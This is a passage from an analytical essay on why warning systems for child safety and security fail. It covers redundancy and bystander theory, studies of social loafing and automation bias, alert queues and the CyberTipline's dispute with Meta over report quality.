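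The ICS logged each case, set deadlines and let managers see who had missed them. This made staff accountable for finishing an assessment on time, which is easier to measure than whether a child is safe, and staff could satisfy the measure by closing a case quickly. The same approach is an obvious remedy for unanswered alerts, but a school dashboard that tracks how fast administrators respond could have the same effect.

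### Fusion centres in the United States

The United States tried a different kind of sharing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its agencies had held separate pieces of information about some of the hijackers. The CIA, for example, knew that two of them had US visas or had travelled to the country, but did not tell the FBI in time. After the attacks, states and cities set up fusion centres, where local police and federal staff work together and pool reports of suspicious activity. The Department of Homeland Security helped fund the centres, and more than 70 existed by 2012.

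That October the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, the result of a two-year inquiry. Its staff read 13 months of draft intelligence reports that federal officers had filed from the centres in 2009 and 2010. The department's own reviewers had cancelled 188 of the 610 drafts, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking privacy rules. Most of the published reports had nothing to do with terrorism. The subcommittee could not find one that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department could only estimate what it had spent, at between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

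The Senate report gives an example of a fusion centre spreading a mistake. In November 2011 the Illinois centre reported that someone in Russia had hacked into a water utility and destroyed a pump. The FBI found no sign of a break-in. A contractor on holiday in Russia had logged in at the utility's request, which a phone call to him would have confirmed.

The Department of Homeland Security objected that the subcommittee's findings were out of date and ignored the centres' value to state and local police. The objection has some merit, because the subcommittee judged the centres mainly by what they sent to Washington. If a centre quickly answers a detective's question about a suspect from the next county, that help may never appear in a federal intelligence report. Terrorist plots are also so rare that 13 months without a success proves little. The cancelled drafts are stronger evidence, because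 they show staff spending time on material that their own department did not think worth passing on.

### Why inquiries keep asking for better sharing

When records are scattered across agencies, staff can miss a pattern that would alarm anyone who saw them all. One participant in Laming's seminars said that when reviewers examine a case after a child has died or suffered serious harm, they assemble a long chronology from GP, hospital and police files and find a pattern emerging long before the end. At the time, each agency had only its own part. In a recent example, the Southport constables who drove AR home did not know his history. People who harm children can also exploit these gaps. Laming noted that some carers take a child to different hospitals to avoid suspicion.

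This argument explains why a social worker fails to act on an injury she has never heard about, but it explains less well why agencies fail to respond to the facts they do have. In *Understanding Communication in Child Protection* (2003), Peter Reder and Sylvia Duncan, two clinicians who studied child deaths, argued that communication means more than transferring information. Recipients have to interpret a message, which they do in light of their workload, their assumptions about the family and their relationship with the sender, and then decide what to do about it. Schwartz's diagnosis, for example, reached the right people, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

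Institutions' rules can also distort a message before anyone sends it. Participants in Laming's seminars explained that other agencies overstated the danger in referrals because social services often responded only to cases that looked like child protection emergencies. A database would have delivered these referrals faster, but it would not have helped social workers tell which ones were exaggerated.

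Reder and Duncan also doubted that more recommendations would help by themselves. In *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report* (2004), they argued that earlier inquiries had already called for better training, practice and resources, and that nobody had adequately made those changes. If so, inquiries may keep recommending better information sharing partly because it is easier to recommend than more staff. They may also keep recommending it because no government has yet managed it well, and ContactPoint's short life does not rule this out.

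### From shared records to machine learning

The British government is now trying again. In May 2026 it published a White Paper, a formal statement of its plans, on youth justice in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives.* (2026) cites the Southport Inquiry and acknowledges that too often no single part of the system takes responsibility for a risk. It also says incompatible computer systems prevent staff from seeing a child's full circumstances.

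England's new Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act creates a duty to share information to protect children and provides for a single identifying number for each child, which would let agencies link the records they already hold. The ministry also wants better case management software for youth justice services, with less repeated data entry, which suggests it has learned something from the ICS.

The White Paper goes further than ContactPoint did. Ministers will explore whether machine learning could use combined records to show practitioners where early support might help most. They say the software would inform staff but not make decisions for them. Researchers have run trials of risk scores in child protection since 2010, but the plans for youth justice are at an early stage. An innovation fund of at least £1.5 million over two years may pay for pilots from 2027.

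The ministry also set up an advisory panel of academics, practitioners and technologists, chaired by the minister Jake Richards, which first met in late June 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026), which summarises the discussion, describes easier data sharing between teachers, social workers, police and youth justice staff as a natural starting point that could also make machine learning possible. Panel members accepted that fragmented data is a problem, but they worried that describing children in terms of risk could itself help to criminalise them. One pointed out that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so a trend in old records may not continue. Some also said that identifying a concern about a child does not mean anyone has the capacity to act on it.

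The Howard League, a penal reform charity, fears the opposite problem in *The youth justice White Paper* (2026), that the state will act on too many children. It notes that about 3,000 children were in custody in 2007, after years in which the government rewarded police for arresting children. In March 2026 there were 345. A model that finds more children to help could draw some of them into a system that would harm them.

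Both worries can be right, because a service may intervene too readily with children who need little help and still have nothing suitable for the few who are dangerous. The White Paper does add capacity through Turnaround, a programme for children on the edge of offending. Turnaround will receive £15.4 million a year for three years, far more than the innovation fund, with a target of helping at least 12,000 more children. But it is voluntary, so families can refuse it, just as AR's family could refuse early help.

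## Does a second watcher make the first less careful?

The British plans for youth justice would add software to the teachers, social workers and police officers who already look for signs of danger. Engineers call this redundancy, which means having more than one component or person do the same job so that the system still works if one fails. Redundancy makes aircraft safer, but a teacher, unlike an aircraft part, knows about the backup and may look less carefully because of it.

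### The case for a backup

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau published *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, a defence of overlap in government. He told a story about an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem. The pilot said he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is so redundant.

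Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which administrators usually treated as waste, could make an organisation more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes his central claim, taken from the mathematician John von Neumann, that the probability of failure "decreases exponentially" as an organisation adds backups. Jonathan Bendor, a later writer on redundancy in government, used the example of a car with two separate brake circuits, each with a one in ten chance of failing. Both fail together one time in a hundred, and a third circuit reduces the chance of total failure to one in a thousand.

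The same calculation applies to people watching for danger. A watcher who catches 80% of dangers misses 20%. If a second watcher is just as good, and the two make their mistakes independently, the share that both miss is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

But a backup protects only the step it duplicates. Acquisition Talk, a blog about military purchasing, contrasts Landau's argument with processes in which every step must work. If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole succeeds 36.6% of the time. Turning a warning into effective action takes fewer steps, but every one of them must also work.

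Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, argued that managers who cut an organisation to the minimum make it vulnerable to a single mistake. They wanted independent experts to search for the faults that could ruin a whole programme, and managers to add redundancy only there. They noted that the Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems and two human pilots plus an automatic one.

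The effect also depends on whether the new watcher does the same job as the old one. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, separate two things that military planners often call by the same name. In "true redundancy", identical units do the same task and the commander needs only one to succeed, as when a message travels by several routes. In "expanded capacity", the commander uses the output of every unit, as when an army raises more armoured divisions. Two teachers on the same playground back each other up, while two teachers on separate playgrounds can watch more children. Software that reads documents no adult would have opened is closer to expanded capacity, so there is less existing care for it to reduce.

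### How far can two watchers relax?

Landau's calculation assumes a watcher's performance is fixed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on government for making the same assumption, which leaves out competition between agencies and the temptation to let somebody else do the work.

Suppose that each of the two watchers relaxes because the other is there, and now catches only 50% of dangers. Together they miss 0.50 × 0.50, or 25%, which is worse than the 20% that one careful watcher missed. The break-even point is the individual miss rate, m, at which the pair does exactly as well as the careful person alone:

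m² = 0.20, so m = √0.20 ≈ 0.447.

Two watchers who would each catch 80% of dangers alone can therefore drop to 55% each before the pair does worse than one watcher alone. Better watchers have less room to become careless, since two who would each catch 95% alone must still catch about 78% each as a pair.

A teacher may become less careful when software is also watching, but the software's accuracy doesn't depend on the teacher. If a teacher used to catch 80% of dangers alone and the software catches 50%, the two together catch more than the teacher did alone as long as the teacher still catches more than 60%. If the software catches only 30%, the teacher has to stay above 71%. If the software catches 80%, the teacher could stop looking altogether and the school would still catch 80%, but it would have paid for the software without catching any more dangers.

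These figures assume that the watchers make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that 10 of every 100 dangers leave no sign that either watcher could see. A watcher who catches 80 of the 100 misses those 10 and 10 others. A second watcher of the same quality would catch about nine of the others, but none of the 10 that leave no sign. Together they would miss about 11% of dangers, almost three times the 4% in the simple calculation. A second watcher also adds false alarms. If each watcher wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless pupils, the school has to look into 2% of them.

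### Three ways a backup can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards on its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan called this the simplest and most tempting response to the threat, but gave three reasons why it might make the sites less secure.

One is common-cause failure, a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Sagan's example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces, is an aircraft with several engines. An extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would do this. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, a figure invented here for illustration, a plane crashes 10%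 of the time with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine makes the plane less safe because the added chance of a fire outweighs the added protection. Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

Safeguards can also share a weakness, even if none causes another to fail. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Similarly, a teacher and a scanner that both depend on what a pupil does at school will both miss plans he makes at home on his own phone.

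Sagan's second reason is what he called social shirking, in which people become less reliable because they believe others will make up for it. He thought engineers had mostly ignored it because engines are unaware of each other. Norman, a specialist in how people use technology, suspected shirking in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which had switches installed upside down even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. He believed fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the error. That is a guess, since the reviewers may all have missed it because they relied on the same misleading information.

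The remaining danger is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan cites research finding that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet. A hospital that cut its night staff after installing bedroom sensors would be overcompensating in a similar way.

Sagan also read the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as overcompensation. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, and the second was supposed to hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster, at first supported postponing it because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold then stiffened both rings, so the accident was also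 a common-cause failure.

Landau and Chisholm drew nearly the opposite lesson from Challenger, blaming NASA's pursuit of efficiency. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose account Sagan disputed, thought NASA's rules and engineering culture had made people accept a growing risk as normal. The managers' change of mind supports Sagan's reading of that night and shows that they needed to ask whether cold could make both O-rings fail, but it doesn't show that NASA would have been safer with only one.

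### How quickly does care decline?

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn accepted that guards affect one another's performance. But he argued that Sagan had shown only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use, not that extra guards were useless. Much depended on how quickly shirking grew as guards were added, and nobody had published data on that.

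Sagan's illustration started with one guard who was 75% effective, and each new guard took 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, nobody was effective. Bunn thought this implausible, because experienced managers around the world employ large guard forces. He instead assumed that each new guard reduced everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, and then tried a loss of 5%. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

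| Guards | Each new guard costs the others 15 points | Each new guard costs the others 15% | Each new guard costs the others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps even under Sagan's assumption. The disagreement is mostly about third and later guards, which matters for a child whose case already involves a school, a police force, a social worker and a clinic.

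Bunn also described ways more guards could make each one better. Guards at some American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. A larger force might stay and fight. Warnings could work similarly. A teacher who thinks nobody will respond has little reason to report a worrying essay, but might start reporting if the school hired a second counsellor. However, the counsellor would add capacity to act on warnings, which a scanner doesn't do.

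Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. An earlier version of the paper describes a site that needs the strength of ten fully effective guards and starts with eight. Managers hire more whenever security seems too low, but they take months to recognise a change in security and months to recruit. In one run, the managers could not supervise the larger force properly, and terrorists infiltrated it. Security rose at first but fell before reaching the target, so common-cause failure made the hiring policy backfire.

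Shirking alone did not cause a backfire. It wasted money and made infiltration worse by leading managers to hire more people, but security eventually reached its target. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration later because managers opened more risky facilities as security improved.

The result for shirking depends heavily on the numbers Ghaffarzadegan chose. He assumed that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when a site has 20% more guards than it needs and to 60% when it has 50% more, and never drops below 55%. At a site that needs ten attentive guards, twelve distracted guards therefore do the work of 8.4, and fifteen do the work of nine. The managers in the simulation succeed because they keep hiring until they have about 17, enough to match the ten attentive guards. A school that buys one monitoring product and stops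 could be left with an extra watcher that has made things worse.

### The seizure experiment

The best-known evidence for shirking comes from an experiment prompted by reports of a murder. In 1964 a man killed Kitty Genovese in New York, and *The New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their homes without helping or calling the police. The story was at least exaggerated. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) found no evidence that 38 people had watched and done nothing, and *Bystander Effect*, a recent textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, says only that neighbours "were thought to have heard" her cries. But the report led two psychologists to ask why a crowd might fail to help.

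Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, proposed that the presence of other people spreads both the responsibility for acting and the blame for not acting. Someone who can't see what the others are doing may also assume that one of them has already called for help. This is called diffusion of responsibility.

The experimenters recruited 72 students at New York University for what they described as a discussion of college life. Each student sat alone in a small room and spoke over an intercom to other participants, whose voices were actually recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to choke and beg for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people could hear him too. The intercom carried only one voice at a time, so the students could not find out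 what anyone else was doing. The experimenters measured how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85% reported the emergency before the victim's voice cut off, about two minutes after he had begun to speak again. The figure was 62% for those who believed one other person was listening and 31% for those who believed four others were. After six minutes, all the students who thought they were alone had reported it, compared with only 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

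The victim's chances did not fall in the same way, because a larger group has more people who might help. If each of five listeners has a 31% chance of reporting by the end of the fit, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

The same calculation gives 86% for two listeners, against 85% for one. By that point, diffusion of responsibility had almost exactly cancelled the benefit of extra people, so the victim was no worse off. The delay was more serious, because after 45 seconds the victim had about a 50% chance of help from a person who thought they were alone, and none from a group of five.

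The 85% and 31% figures each come from a group of only 13 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent; their hands trembled and they asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected them. If it did affect them without their realising it, asking staff whether a new monitoring system has changed their behaviour would not be a good way to find out.

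### The volunteer's dilemma

Diffusion of responsibility can also arise among people who think clearly and want the danger stopped. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a problem he called the volunteer's dilemma. Any one of N people can prevent a loss by acting. Anyone who acts loses an amount c, but if nobody acts, everyone loses a larger amount, L. They must all decide at once, without talking.

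A person who acts pays c for certain. A person who abstains loses L only if the other N − 1 people all abstain too. Call each person's chance of abstaining q. The expected cost of abstaining is then L × q^(N−1). If this were less than c, everybody would prefer to abstain, and if it were more, everybody would prefer to act. When everyone follows the same strategy, the only stable point is where the two are equal:

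c = L × q^(N−1), so q = (c/L)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody acts if all N abstain, which happens with probability

q^N = (c/L)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose the burden of acting is a tenth the size of the loss, so c/L = 0.1. One person alone always acts, because a burden of 0.1 is better than a loss of 1. With two people, each abstains 10% of the time, and both abstain 1% of the time. With five, each abstains 56% of the time, and nobody acts about 5.6% of the time. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 10% but never exceeds it.

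Two remedies follow from the formula. One is to make acting easier, which a simple reporting form could do. If the burden of acting falls to a hundredth of the loss, the chance that none of the five acts drops from 5.6% to 0.3%. The other is to give the job to one particular person and make sure all five know it. That person then acts, and the rest can safely leave it to them. This outcome is also stable, because the named person knows that nobody else will step in.

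In Diekmann's game, each person who fails to act shares the loss, but when a real official wrongly closes a file, the loss falls mainly on the victim. Unless the official cares enough about that loss or expects to answer for it, they may have more to lose by acting than by not acting, and would then do nothing even when working alone. So naming an owner works better if the owner is also accountable.

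A person can watch for danger more or less carefully. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modelled a team whose members each choose how hard to look, knowing that all of them face a penalty if an error gets through. In this model, each new member leads the others to try less hard. The team can become more or less reliable as it grows, depending on how the burden of effort changes.

A borderline case shows how this works. Let m be the share of errors that each of n watchers misses, and B the penalty each expects if an error gets past everyone. Suppose that every halving of m costs a watcher the same additional effort. The marginal cost of care is then k/m, where k is a constant. Each person looks harder until this equals the benefit, which is B × m^(n−1). So

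m^n = k/B.

The left side is the share of errors the whole team misses, and the right side doesn't depend on n. If a person working alone would choose to miss 4%, two people would each choose to miss 20%, and together they would still miss 4%. Landau's calculation also gives 4%, but here adding the second watcher doesn't reduce the share of errors missed.

### Checking a machine's work

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because it is shared. Several experiments have studied it in people who monitor automated equipment. These experiments resemble the work of supervising software more closely than the seizure study does.

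In *Monitoring and cross-checking automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 people three tasks modelled on the control room of a chemical plant, including checking a highly reliable automated process. Some participants thought they were solely responsible for the checks, and others thought a crewmate was making them too. Those who thought they had a crewmate checked significantly less. Even the combined number of checks by both crewmates did not differ significantly from the number made by one person working alone.

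Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, then tested individual feedback as a remedy. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than a single person. People who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as those working alone, and their team did better than a single person. A watcher who catches 80% of failures alone would catch 60% after a 25% reduction, just above the break-even point. Two such watchers would together catch 84% if their mistakes were independent, and a small study could easily fail to detect that four-point gain.

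In those experiments, both people watched at the same time. Schools and police forces more often check in sequence, with one person or program reviewing another's work. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey studied pairs who inspected chemical products one after the other. When the second inspectors learned that their partners made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

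Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot. In their study, 42 students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. The pictures were blurred, and students had to move a small square over the board with a mouse to bring each part into focus, which let the researchers record where they looked. Some students worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter they left out five of the 24 defects.

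People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups uncovered similar areas of the boards and searched for a similar time, and both said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suggested that people working with the robot looked without paying full attention. This kind of inattention would not show up in a log of how long a reviewer kept an alert open.

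The statistical evidence is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, people filled gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot, and showed no difference in performance.

The study's results are also more favourable to the robot than the headline comparison suggests. In the last quarter, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects. If the students kept those marks and added the 3.3 they found themselves, each pair caught about 22, or 93%. People working alone found around 80% over the whole experiment. The pair still did better than a person alone, even though the students had become less careful.

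Social loafing, in which people make less effort because they share the work, is hard to separate from automation bias, in which they trust an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves. Automation bias may lead a reviewer to miss a danger because the software did not flag it, or to accept a wrong flag. A reviewer can have both problems at once.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how wrong suggestions affected 27 radiologists as they rated how suspicious breast scans looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. Expertise helped, but wrong suggestions still misled specialists who had the scan in front of them. Part of the drop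 reflects the benefit of seeing a correct answer, because the study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided work.

Some evidence suggests that the effect persists when the machine is off. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the centres adopted it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If the AI was the cause, doctors had become less able or less inclined to look for themselves, which would matter whenever a system was down or could not detect a danger.

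### When people do step in

Real emergencies often draw more help than the seizure experiment would suggest. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot and colleagues (2020) examined CCTV footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. In 91% of the conflicts, at least one bystander intervened by trying to calm people down, block a blow or pull someone away. Intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present.

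This contradicts the popular belief that a crowd leaves the victim with less chance of help, but it does not prove that people in a crowd feel as responsible as people on their own. If a lone passer-by would step in half the time and each member of a crowd of ten would independently step in only a fifth of the time, somebody in the crowd would still step in 89% of the time. Fischer and colleagues' (2011) review of earlier experiments found that the bystander effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous. One likely reason is that a dangerous emergency is easier to recognise. In the street, people can also see whether anyone else has acted, which the students in their separate rooms could not do.

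Many warnings in police, school and health files resemble the seizure experiment more than a street fight. A worrying essay doesn't look like an emergency, and the person who reads it may not know whether a colleague has already reported it. The officers who passed on concerns about the Southport attacker rarely heard what happened next. Software is well suited to showing everyone involved what the others have done, which could make handling a warning more like witnessing a street fight.

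Giving one person the job of watching makes them much more likely to act. In an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Moriarty published in 1975, a researcher left a blanket and a radio near a stranger on a New York beach and walked away. Another researcher then took the radio. Under otherwise similar conditions, 95% of strangers tried to stop the thief when the owner had asked them to keep an eye on their things, compared with 20% when the owner had only made small talk.

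Cymek's experiment on feedback and Moriarty's on the beach both support making one person responsible for watching for a danger and letting them know that somebody will check how well they did it. *Lean back or lean in?* reviews research on social loafing that also supports this approach. People try less when nobody can identify or judge their contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when a colleague performs well, or when their own work only repeats that colleague's. An administrator who reviews alerts from a very accurate scanner and gets no feedback could meet all four conditions.

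### From the laboratory to organisations

The experiments apply most directly to a person who checks the output of a reliable machine and rarely finds a mistake. A school employee reviewing alerts or a nurse using a bedroom sensor fits that description fairly well, although the laboratory tasks lasted hours rather than years. *Lean back or lean in?* suggests that laboratory experiments may understate loafing, because participants assume that someone is studying them. Professional pride, training and the fear of an inquiry could instead make workers loaf less than the participants did.

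Extending the results to whole agencies is more speculative. The participants were individuals, mostly strangers to one another, and none of the experiments put two organisations in charge of the same child. Gaps in the agencies' legal duties could also explain the inaction at Southport, and these would need a different remedy, because feedback to individual officers could reduce loafing but would not give a police force new legal powers.

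The idea that monitoring software makes teachers less watchful is also still conjecture. The studies of radiologists and bowel doctors make it plausible, but those doctors were looking at the same images as the AI. A teacher sees a pupil's face, friendships and behaviour in the corridor, which software that scans accounts doesn't cover. She therefore has less reason to relax, provided she knows what the software doesn't cover. If she believes it detects danger in general, she may relax anyway.

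A school district could test whether monitoring software makes teachers less careful by counting the concerns they raise on their own before and after it buys the software. It could then compare the change with that in districts that have not bought it. A fall would be a warning sign, though it might also mean that the software was reporting the same concerns first. Bunn proposed a more direct test for nuclear sites, using the mock attacks that their guards already had to face. Airports similarly insert fictional images of weapons among the X-rays of real bags. A district could slip an invented but alarming essay into teachers' marking, both in schools that use the software and in schools that don't, and see which teachers report it.

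## What happens to the people who must answer the alerts?

Someone has to read every alert that monitoring software sends, usually on top of reports from teachers, relatives and neighbours. A team that could cope with its old workload may then miss cases it would once have caught.

### Why most of the flags are false

Suppose that ten people in a population of one million are planning serious violence and nobody has reported them. Software scans everyone's messages, catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other people. It produces

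10 × 0.90 = 9 real flags and

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Of the 1,009 alerts, 9 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 0.9%. In the earlier school district example it was about 8%, even though that software wrongly flagged ten times as large a share of people, because the danger there was 100 times as common.

A more sensitive system would hardly help. If the software caught all ten threats, the share of flags that are real would rise only to 1%. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.01% of people, that share would rise to about 8%.

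### A queue that is already full

Now suppose that the unit receiving these flags can review 200 reports in the same period. It already gets 200 from the public, ten of them real, and it reviews them all. The 1,009 machine flags then join the queue, which now holds 1,209 reports, 19 of them real. If staff take 200 in no particular order, the expected number of real cases they review is

200 × 19/1,209 ≈ 3.

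The unit now has almost twice as many real warnings as before but reviews only a third as many as it used to. This happened even though the software performed as its makers promised and nobody became careless. If one of the missed people later killed someone, an inquiry would find that the unit had a warning about that person and had not reviewed it.

Good triage, a quick sort to decide which cases get a full review, could reverse the result. Suppose someone glances at each machine flag, discards 95% of the false ones and keeps eight of the nine real ones. The unit then reviews the remaining 58 flags and has room for 142 reports from the public, about seven of which will be real. In total, it reviews about 15 real cases instead of ten. But glancing at 1,009 flags also takes time, as the table shows.

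| How the unit handles its reports | Real cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| Public reports only | 10 |
| Everything in one unsorted queue | 3 |
| Quick sort that takes no time | 15 |
| Each quick look takes a twentieth as long as a full review | 13 |
| Each quick look takes a tenth as long as a full review | 10 |

Software could also do the sorting. To match the original ten cases, it would have to rank the queue so that the top sixth contained just over half of the real threats. That seems achievable if real and false reports read differently. Otherwise, neither a person nor a program could sort them without more information.

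### The CyberTipline

The United States has had a reporting system with this problem since 1998. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit funded mostly by the government, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of online child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires online platforms to report sexual abuse images of children when they learn of them. It does not require them to search, but many do. Their software compares uploads with digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known images, and some platforms also use machine learning to find new ones. NCMEC tries to work out where the suspect and the child are, then sends the report to the police there. Many American reports go to one of 61 regional task forces, which investigate them or pass them to local police.

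The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014 and 36.2 million in 2023. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million for 2025, including about 170,000 from the public. The total fell partly because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began grouping copies of the same viral image into one report. Of the 2025 reports, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 as urgent, or about one in 400, and about 1.9 million concerned a known American state.

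Many of these reports are accurate, unlike the false flags in the invented example, but give the police little to act on. Images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. People also share illegal images as jokes or in outrage, and platforms have to report those as well.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed 66 people about the system, including police officers, NCMEC staff, platform employees and lawyers. A single task force detective could be responsible for 2,000 reports a year. One officer said that following up one tip could take six months of searches, interviews and forensic work, and that ten more detectives would not be enough without a team to support them.

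Officers received so many reports that they had to triage them, but they had little to base their decisions on. Two reports might each describe one person uploading one image, yet investigating the first might lead nowhere while investigating the second might uncover continuing abuse. One report about a single image led to five arrests, including that of a man selling his own son for abuse. Officers often gave priority to people whose names they recognised, such as registered sex offenders or local teachers, though an abuser unknown to the police may be just as dangerous.

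Between 5% and 7.6% of reports sent to the task forces lead to an arrest, depending on the estimate. One officer calculated that 3.8% of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child being blackmailed over sexual images. Even these small percentages represent large numbers of children, and Grossman and colleagues called the system enormously valuable. How useful a report seemed depended on who received it. One local officer called 90% of his reports "garbage", while an officer in a well-resourced department said very few of his were truly useless.

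Fear of blame has made some police forces less willing to take reports. In a case that Seattle helped to settle in 2008, a foster parent who was abusing children was arrested six months after a task force received a report. Neither police department involved had told child protection services, although state law required it, and the settlement came to $10.5 million. Some local forces have since left the task force network, partly to avoid similar claims, and their reports go back to the task force. The number of participating forces has still grown since 2016, but these departures show that accountability can discourage an organisation from taking responsibility for a risk if it is free to decline and lacks the staff to do the job.

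### The dispute over Meta's reports

The REPORT Act of 2024 also required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which someone contacts a child for sexual purposes. In 2025 reports of enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking by 323%. NCMEC believes the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of a crime that platforms used to leave unreported. The new duty also requires harder judgements, because deciding what a conversation means is harder than matching a known image.

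Meta's reports to NCMEC in 2025 were too numerous and still missed some of the most urgent cases. Meta sent nearly 11 million, about half of the total. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises a March 2026 letter in which NCMEC described the reports' failings to Senator Chuck Grassley. NCMEC found problems of quality and consistency with nearly 1.2 million reports of enticement and trafficking, and investigators could not pursue many of them. Meta had also sent duplicates and violent material unrelated to children, and its AI tool for detecting users who lie about their age had produced false positives. On 11 occasions, Meta had failed to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts.

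In its reply to Grassley that May, Meta (2026) said police had told it that the age tool's reports did not adequately explain why the company thought a self-declared adult was really a child. Investigators therefore could not persuade a judge to let them request the account's records, and they had too few staff to visit every possible child based on the report alone. Meta said it had since rewritten the explanation and included at least 30 messages of conversation in every text-based report. From December 2025 it also labelled cases in which only the software's estimate suggested that the user was a child. These changes address the assessment step, because an officer can do little with even a correct flag without seeing the reason for it.

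Meta disputed much of NCMEC's account. It attributed the duplicates to wider scanning on Instagram in mid-2025 and the violent material to a technical fault, and said it had fixed both. It accepted that the surge in enticement reports after the REPORT Act had made triage harder for the police. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC introduced a lower-priority category for sexual conversations without aggravating features. Reports in this category were not supposed to go straight to the task forces, but in January 2026 Meta found that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them there. Meta said that correcting the error cut the number of reports not involving abuse images that reached the task forces by about 45%. If so, much of the officers' burden came from a routing error that better detection would not have fixed.

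Meta said NCMEC had asked it to escalate only the most urgent suicide cases. A stricter threshold means fewer alerts for people to read, but it also makes it more likely that a child in danger will be missed. Both sides could therefore be right about the 11 omissions.

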